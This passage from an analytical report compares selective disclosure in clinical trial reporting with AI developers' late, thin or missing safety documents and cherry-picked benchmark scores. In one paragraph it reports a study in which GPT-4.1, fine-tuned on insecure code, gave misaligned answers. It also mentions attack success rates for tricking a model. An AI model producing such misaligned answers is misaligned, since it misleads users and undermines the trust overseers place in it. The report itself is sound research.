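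Sponsors still have several ways to stay outside the system or delay:

- The reporting requirement does not cover phase 1 trials, which are usually small early tests of a drug's safety, or feasibility studies of medical devices.
- A sponsor can obtain a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product, or has not approved it for the use under study. The certificate has a time limit, but it postpones disclosure when outsiders know least about the product.
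- Many foreign trials are on the US registry voluntarily. In October 2020, 1,468 completed trials sponsored by leading British universities had no results there, and the US law covered only four of them, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.
- A sponsor can register late, after seeing some of the data. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered only 64% of 1,091 trials in advance.
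- A sponsor can register a vague outcome. If an entry promises "improvement in depression" and the trial uses three rating scales at four points in time, the researchers have 12 results to choose from, and no reader can prove that they switched.

### Who reports on time

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured how well sponsors obeyed the Final Rule. They downloaded the whole registry, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019, and applied the rule's criteria to each entry. They excluded 666 trials with certificates of delay, about one in seven of those that would otherwise have been due.

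Of the remaining 4,209 trials, sponsors had submitted results within the one-year legal deadline for 1,722 (41%), and on time or late for 2,686 (64%). The other 1,523 had no results on the registry. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

These figures cover only the registry, and some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. In the California study, 69% of trials had a journal article and 46% had registry results. But DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research showing that registry results, which sponsors must enter in tables, are in many respects more complete than the corresponding articles.

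DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-commercial sponsors, after adjusting for other features of the trials. If a university trial had a 30% chance of being on time, a similar company trial would have a 57% chance. US government bodies did worst, with 31% of their trials on time. If sponsors were mainly hiding bad results, one might expect companies to have the worst record, since they have the most money at stake.

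Experience made an even larger difference. The odds of reporting at all were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. This suggests that many sponsors lack the staff or systems to do the paperwork. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centres, supports that explanation. Only 28% of centres with fewer than 100 trial records had an electronic system to manage their obligations, compared with 82% of those with more than 1,000. Centres outside a national network of research hubs had about a quarter of a full-time post for this work.

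Companies submitted many of their results just before the deadline, but once a trial was overdue, a company's trial was more likely than a university's to stay unreported. Neglect explains this pattern less well. Companies may have been holding back the results they least wanted to publish. Or the overdue company trials may have come disproportionately from small companies that had run out of money or dropped the product, while universities were slowly working through a backlog. DeVito and colleagues didn't know the missing results, so their study can't pass the first step of the three-part test for any of these trials.

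Widespread neglect also makes deliberate concealment easier. In Dye's model, a sponsor that neglects to report its results, good or bad, has the same effect as one with no evidence, because both give silence an innocent explanation. If 10% of sponsors are negligent, the 24% of the others with the worst results can stay silent and appear negligent. Registration therefore makes silence suspicious only if most sponsors with nothing to hide report on time.

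### Switched outcomes in five journals

A sponsor can also publish results but report different outcomes from those it registered, without saying so. This is called outcome switching, and registration was supposed to let journals catch it. Goldacre and colleagues tested whether journals did in the COMPare project, which examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015.

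For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, they used the last registry entry from before the start date. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome. Researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome, so the team counted a change as correct if the article declared it. This is the standard in CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines whose listed endorsers included all five journals.

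In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes. They reported 451 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without declaring that they were new. The team sent the journal a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
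|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals* published letters immediately, but mostly as online comments. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

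The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and did not have space to report every secondary outcome. Lack of space is a weak excuse, because its articles added an average of 2.9 undeclared outcomes each. The journal also said that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and protocol, but this comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

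Editors at *Annals* made a more serious objection. They said that registry entries are often vague or out of date, that the protocol is a better guide, and that planned measures sometimes turn out to be wrong. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But COMPare accepted declared changes and preferred protocols where it could get them. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial. *Annals* had stated that one trial's protocol was available on request, but the drug company Gilead told COMPare it was confidential. *Annals* later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

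Goldacre and colleagues may have made some errors, since matching outcomes takes judgement. They posted their coding sheets online, where authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes, and acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one hepatitis C trial, but Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

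COMPare showed that switching was common, but didn't establish that it was strategic. The registry or protocol independently records what the researchers planned to measure, but not the results of any measures they omitted. The FDA's files supplied those results for the antidepressant trials. COMPare also didn't examine whether the switches made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, eight of which had examined this. In those eight, the switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate because they often couldn't see every result.

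Misunderstanding may plausibly explain many of the switches. Several editors seemed not to know that a change is acceptable if the article declares it, and most of the authors who replied in *The Lancet* also misunderstood the rules. An author who thinks secondary outcomes are optional may leave out an uninteresting one without meaning to mislead. Whatever the motive, the journals could have found the switches by checking a public record, but they didn't hold authors to it.

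### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin asked whether registration changes the results researchers report. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

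Earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as the main result. The best evidence for this explanation is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant cardiovascular benefit on some measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main result afterward, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%), depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier 57%, so such choices could account for the difference, although this doesn't show that the earlier researchers made them.

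Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in positive results. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so the fall probably didn't come from comparing new treatments with effective drugs instead. Selective publication is also unlikely to explain it, because researchers publish nearly all NHLBI trials of this size. Drug companies contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials, which, if anything, should have made positive results more likely.

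The type of outcome changed too. Many of the earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing a heart attack. But a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables suggests that this change doesn't fully explain the drop in positive results. Among trials whose primary outcome was a clinical event such as death, stroke or heart attack, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

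Better medical care is harder to rule out, because a new drug has less room to help if patients in the comparison group already receive good treatment. Deaths offer a partial check, since researchers can't easily redefine them. Five of the earlier trials found significantly fewer deaths from all causes, and at most one of the later trials did. This would fit with new treatments really adding less, but the numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and some earlier trials did not report total deaths.

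The NHLBI also became more involved in running its trials, and its staff may have chosen questions with less certain answers. Very large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 and found that only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

The trials' dates also weaken the case that registration caused the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist, so most of those twelve probably registered after they had begun and may have fixed their outcomes in a protocol long before. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. Because all the trials after 2000 registered and none of the earlier ones did, their data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the time. Registration probably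 contributed to the drop from 57% to 8%, but the size of the drop doesn't measure its effect.

### Notices without fines

The FDA enforces the US reporting law in stages. It sends a sponsor a pre-notice about a possible violation and, if the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, may send a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to act before the FDA can fine it. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists the eight notices and shows no fines for any of them.

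DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. But the FDA told them that it aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on high-risk trials and repeat offenders. In response to a petition, it later agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

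In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. It had found no results for 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law. The equivalent figure in DeVito's study was 36%, so reporting may have improved since 2019. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose what period it had examined or how many of the studies involved drugs rather than devices, so the comparison is loose.

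Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The antidepressant trials show that this has happened, but the 29.6% figure doesn't measure suppression, because the agency did not report whether the missing results were worse than the published ones. Some of the 3,000 trials had public funding. Recipients averaged fewer than one and a half trials each, so the problem also seems to be spread across many sponsors, as one would expect if neglect were a large part of it.

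The FDA has continued to write to individual sponsors. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. The letter to Duchesnay refers to "potential noncompliance" in a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. This is the wording used in a pre-notice, the mildest of the agency's formal steps.

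### Empty documents in the European registry

Since 2022, European Union law has required sponsors of drug trials to post a summary of results, with a version for lay readers, in a registry called CTIS, generally within a year of the trial's end. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, describes a study he led of the first 234 trials whose results were due. He writes that sponsors had posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had published no substantive results for the other 98.

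STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reported that the registration data for the same trials were more than 99% complete. Sponsors almost always filled in the form describing the trial but often failed to report the results. This difference is not in itself a sign of concealment, because describing a plan is easier than analysing data.

Bruckner's team found 47 documents that sponsors had uploaded as results but that lacked data on at least one primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. The European registry accepted summaries as PDF files, and regulators did not check the contents. ClinicalTrials.gov makes sponsors enter results in tables, which staff then review, so it would be harder to submit an empty report there. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) plans to require numerical results in a fixed structure but had not set a date when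 Bruckner wrote.

Sponsors can also redact what they upload. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes registry documents with whole pages blacked out, and says that companies took more care than academic sponsors to remove commercially confidential material. A company may have good reasons for this, but outsiders can't tell whether a blacked-out page contained a trade secret or a disappointing result.

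The EMA runs the registry, while national regulators supervise the trials and can punish sponsors. No regulator had fined anyone under the new law when Bruckner described the study. In France, sponsors had failed to publish results for 17 of the 25 trials due by November 2025, according to a letter to the French regulator from the campaign group Formindep (2026).

In the EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), European regulators promised more email reminders, better monitoring for each country and public counts of trials with results by the end of 2026. They did not promise fines, saying only that member states were considering further measures. According to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026), the EMA had begun to keep its promises by November. National counts will show which countries have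 a problem, but they may put little pressure on individual companies because they don't name them.

Sponsors do better when a regulator has ordered a particular study. The FDA approves some drugs on condition that the company carries out further research. In a July 2026 analysis, companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov or elsewhere, according to RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. This standard is looser than the one-year deadline because it counts journal articles. But these companies also have a product on sale and a regulator waiting for a specific study, whereas the sponsor of an abandoned drug has little to lose by ignoring a reminder.

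## AI model documents that were late, short or missing

In early 2025, AI developers released models with late or missing safety documents. Critics could accuse them only of breaking voluntary promises, whereas a company that misses the deadline for posting a drug trial's results breaks the law. The promises were loosely worded, so it is hard to say whether the developers broke them.

### What the companies promised

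In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other leading developers agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to publish a report on every significant new public release within the commitments' scope. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities if they can be published responsibly. It should also cover the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

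The companies set no deadline for these reports and promised them only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", naming GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as part of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model released since. If it means the time of each new release, the promise covers only models more powerful than any already on the market, and each company decides whether its own model qualifies.

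In May 2024, 16 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, made further promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to be open with the public about how they did so, and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in the process. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it was commercially sensitive to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. The commitments set a deadline for publishing a safety framework but none for reporting on individual models.

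The Seoul promises apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They therefore don't cover a model slightly weaker than the best, however many people use it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Both sets of promises covered the model on almost any reading, but Google published no safety document with it. On 2 April a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

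The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said there was no report yet because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. Yet days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap", according to TIME.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. A footnote in a later edition makes clear that the card describes the experimental model from March, despite the word "Preview" in its title. The card has seven pages and a cover, though press reports counted six or eight. It compares the model with five rival models on about a dozen capability benchmarks.

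Each of the five rows of safety results gives only the change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. In tests of harmful text, for example, violations fell by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean a fall from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Google said violation rates in a separate set of tests were low, but gave no figures. It also listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

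Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

Google supplied much of the missing information in a 17-page update on 28 April. In the 9 May edition, Google explains that its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without precautions, and that it sets an alert threshold well below each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google said it would therefore test models more often and speed up its safeguards.

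Anyone can therefore compare Google's first card with the later ones and see what it left out, which is rarely possible in the AI cases. The first card omitted a warning about cyberattacks, but also the reassuring finding that the model had reached none of the critical levels. The second step of the three-part test requires that the omissions favour the developer, and these did not clearly favour Google.

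The documents also don't show that Google had these results when it published the first card. In April the spokesperson listed two kinds of test that Google had run before release, and the dangerous-capability evaluations were not among them. Google later said that tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would not reach the critical levels. Its method allows this inference because the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is meant to cover models developed before the next round of tests. Google may therefore have released the model first and run these evaluations afterwards. In that case it would have had no results to withhold in March, but it would also have let the public use the model before checking it for dangerous capabilities. Haste explains the missing results at least as well as concealment does, especially since Google published them 12 days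 after the first card.

Google also changed some of its ordinary safety figures for the March model. The improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points for harmful text, but fell from 4.2 to 0.8 for responses to images and from 12.6 to 4.3 for following instructions safely. Google said it had improved its evaluations and warned readers not to compare the new figures with the old ones. Two of the three changes made the model look worse, so Google wasn't simply choosing the most flattering test. But a reader of the first card could not tell how much the figures depended on which evaluations Google used.

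### Government testing and the lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

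Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It said that the institute and other outside testers checked its models as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. Someone who read only the first statement would probably have assumed that government testers saw the model before the public did. Google came closest to selective disclosure in this case with that statement, though it supplied the timing itself. It also named three of its other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

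Google's denial is hard to refute on the wording alone, because the promises set no deadline for a model's report and Google did eventually publish its evaluations. The denial is weakest on the promise to explain how outsiders take part. In April, Google did not answer journalists who asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and the first card mentioned no outside testers. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* calls this an explicit violation but says the late card broke only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

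The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Under those rules, a company could no longer delay a report by calling a release "experimental". The lawmakers also wanted Google to name its outside testers and say when they had tested the model.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card. An OpenAI spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Google had published its document late, whereas OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need one.

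OpenAI justified the label by pointing out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It released those two models two days after GPT-4.1, but o3-mini was already available. In the comparison tables of Google's two cards, o3-mini scores 79.7% on a set of hard science questions, and GPT-4.1 scores 66.3%. On a test of fixing real software bugs, however, GPT-4.1 scores 54.6% and o3-mini 49.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat both on the software test with 70.3%, although the companies ran that test in different ways. So GPT-4.1 was behind the best models, but whether it was behind OpenAI's other models depended on the task.

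The label fits the Seoul definition fairly well. It fits the White House commitments only if the frontier is taken to move with each release, because GPT-4.1 was probably more powerful than any model available in July 2023. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety evaluations. Within about a month, OpenAI was offering GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and a smaller version to all users.

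The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that it had done the same kind of testing on its stronger models. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A weaker model would probably not reach those thresholds either, but this is only an inference, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at something dangerous.

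The inference is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. A less capable model can still be easier to manipulate or more prone to harmful answers, and outsiders soon found signs of both in GPT-4.1. The AI researcher Owain Evans led a study in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than GPT-4o, including on topics such as gender roles, according to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*.

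The security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 with instructions like those a business might already have written for the older model. It got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions based on OpenAI's advice. One of its researchers told CyberScoop that most organisations would probably reuse their old instructions and inherit new vulnerabilities. SplxAI sells security services, so it has an interest in finding problems, but a customer might expect a system card to include this kind of practical information.

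These tests are independent evidence about the model, but they don't show what OpenAI knew. OpenAI may never have run similar tests, or may have run them and found nothing alarming. The GPT-4.1 case therefore fails the first step of the three-part test. It also fits Dye's explanation of why silence can be safe. Google had announced that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so journalists could keep asking for the results. With GPT-4.1, outsiders didn't know whether any unpublished results existed.

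The exclusion also does more lasting damage to the public record than the delay. Critics could check what Google's first card had lacked once the company published its results, but they can't do that when a company never intends to write the document.

### Why page counts mislead

Other releases in 2025 varied just as much. The table shows how long readers waited for a safety document, using dates from TIME, TechCrunch, and Kahn and Nolan.

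| Release in 2025 | Safety document | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research tool (February) | System card | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Model card without dangerous-capability results | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Updated card with those results | 34 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April) | None planned | – |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (April) | System card | Within a day |
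| xAI's Grok 4 (July) | None at release | – |

Of its three releases in the table, OpenAI published a system card promptly for o3, published another late, and decided not to write one for GPT-4.1. Lack of capacity is a weak explanation for that decision, because the company could produce a card on time when it chose to. But preparing the o3 card may have taken up the staff who would have written one for GPT-4.1.

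Meta's card for Llama 4, which came out in April, was about as short as Google's first card and drew similar criticism. By 2026 some documents were far longer. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, about 30 times the length of Google's card from a year earlier, though a difference in page count doesn't show how much more open one developer is than another.

A document's length depends on how many tests the developer ran, how many versions of the model it covers and how much of each test it reproduces. Two of the seven pages in Google's first card cover capability benchmarks and how Google ran them. A single table in the May edition is more useful for judging the model's dangers than the whole first card, because it gives the main dangerous-capability results in four areas and shows whether the model reached each critical level.

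Longer documents can still have important gaps. In the May edition's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google reports only its own evaluations, although outsiders had also tested the model. Google had not run open-ended tests of chemical risks and said that the outside testers covered chemistry, so the section omits the only open-ended test results on chemical risks.

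A better comparison than page counts would check whether each document covers a fixed list of subjects, including which version the developer tested, when it ran the tests and who else took part.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have used a fixed list of this kind since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89% of the scores, then settled the rest by discussion. Companies could see their draft scores and supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

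The average final score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Risk indicators met, out of 5 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 1 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | Researchers |
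| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Researchers |

The total score is a poor guide to how open a company is about safety, because every indicator counts equally. A company gets as much credit for revealing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk evaluations on time. Writer scored more than twice as high as OpenAI overall but met fewer of the risk indicators.

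The Index also scores only one flagship model per company. OpenAI's was o3, so the company got the point on the indicator for reporting risk evaluations at release, and the missing card for GPT-4.1 did not affect its score. Google's was Gemini 2.5, and the company did not get the point on that indicator.

### What the fall from 58 to 41 means

The 17-point drop exaggerates how much less companies disclosed. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for a loose description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

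The set of companies changed as well. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, based on the published scores, which reflects both the new indicators and any real change in what they disclosed. Seven of the nine scored lower, including Meta (60 to 31), Mistral (55 to 18) and OpenAI (49 to 35), while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. All nine were scored on the same new indicators, so the new indicators alone can't explain why the gap between Meta and IBM grew from four points in 2024 to 64.

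Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers had to compile from public sources. One reason is that a company can reveal things in its report that it has never published, such as how it organises its development staff.

Companies willing to prepare a report may also be more open in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that anyone can verify, such as whether a company has released its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. That gap is much narrower than the one in total scores, so much of the overall difference probably comes from the reporting method. A low score can mean that a company published little or that it refused to prepare a report.

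According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral stopped preparing their own, although Anthropic still discussed its scores with the researchers at length. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

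### Capabilities, risks and information that companies withdrew

Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

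That imbalance favours the companies, but the Index scored only what they disclosed, so it can't show whether the other nine had risk results to withhold. Some may not have run the tests, which can require specialists in subjects such as biology. Others, like Google, published results later.

An omission is more revealing when a company used to publish the information, because the company has shown that it can collect and publish it. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but it gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had identified Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power, but later stopped naming the supplier. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published no such list for Llama 4.

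OpenAI also became less open about how it enforces its rules. It explained in the GPT-4 system card how it used human reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found much less on this in the o3 system card.

Other apparent declines in transparency are less clear. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip hours, but not the number of chips. Meta lost a point for this, although chip hours are arguably a better measure of the scale of training. Mistral lost a point for open weights because its flagship was now a closed model, which is a change in its business as much as in its reporting.

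These withdrawals still don't pass the three-part test. The old figures describe earlier models, so they can't show what the companies would have had to reveal about the new ones. Most of the missing facts also concern data and computing power, where commercial secrecy is a reasonable explanation. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. IBM showed that disclosure is possible by meeting every indicator on data and computing. But it put the cost of one of its models at only about $10 million and may have had fewer secrets to protect.

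Secrecy is a weaker explanation for Meta's missing list of harmful behaviours. But the list would have described Meta's intentions rather than Llama 4's performance, so its absence doesn't show that Meta was hiding a bad result.

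## Which AI test results are published

A developer that publishes a long report on the day of release can still fill it with its best scores. For each score, the developer chooses a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them), a version of the model and the test settings. Readers usually see one number and can't tell how many others the developer could have published.

### Choices behind a single score

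Models can rank differently on benchmarks that cover related skills. GPT-4.1 scored higher than o3-mini at fixing software bugs but lower on hard science questions, so OpenAI could have made either model look better by reporting only one of the two tests.

Developers also typically finish development with a few candidate versions of a model, each slightly better than the others at something (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). A developer can test all of them and report the highest score, or publish a score for one version and release another.

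Outsiders have the most trouble seeing a test's settings. These include the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer, the number of attempts, and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The number of attempts can greatly change a safety result. Suppose 5% of attempts to trick a model succeed, independently of one another. A developer can accurately report either a 5% success rate for attacks or a 54% chance that an attacker who tries 15 times will succeed at least once.

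Reiter (2025) reports that OpenAI published a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, than the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the test himself. Reiter says that OpenAI's changes to the test settings could perhaps be justified, but that they made comparisons with other systems meaningless, and he calls this gaming the benchmark. Such a gap can also arise innocently, because developers know how to get the best out of their own models, and an outsider with a clumsier set-up will get a score that is too low. A developer's carefully tuned score misleads readers when it appears next to a rival's score from a standard run.

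### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of the votes.

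Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They found that some companies were testing many unnamed versions at once, and attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no unnamed versions from academic labs. Companies did not have to publish the scores of every version they tested, so they could publish only the best.

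To estimate the gain from publishing only the best score, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their fuller account. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain.

Their experiments on the real site are more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a small model made by the AI company Cohere, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The benefit of picking the better score is smaller than these gaps of 17 and 38 points, because a company that submitted one version at random would on average score halfway between the two. Picking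 the better one therefore gained about 9 points in the first case and 19 in the second.

Luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

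Choosing a version that is really better is ordinary product development, and it misleads nobody if the company releases that version. Choosing a version is misleading if users get a different one, or if the chosen one is better only at winning votes on the Arena.

There is some evidence of both problems. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason might be that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave to users.

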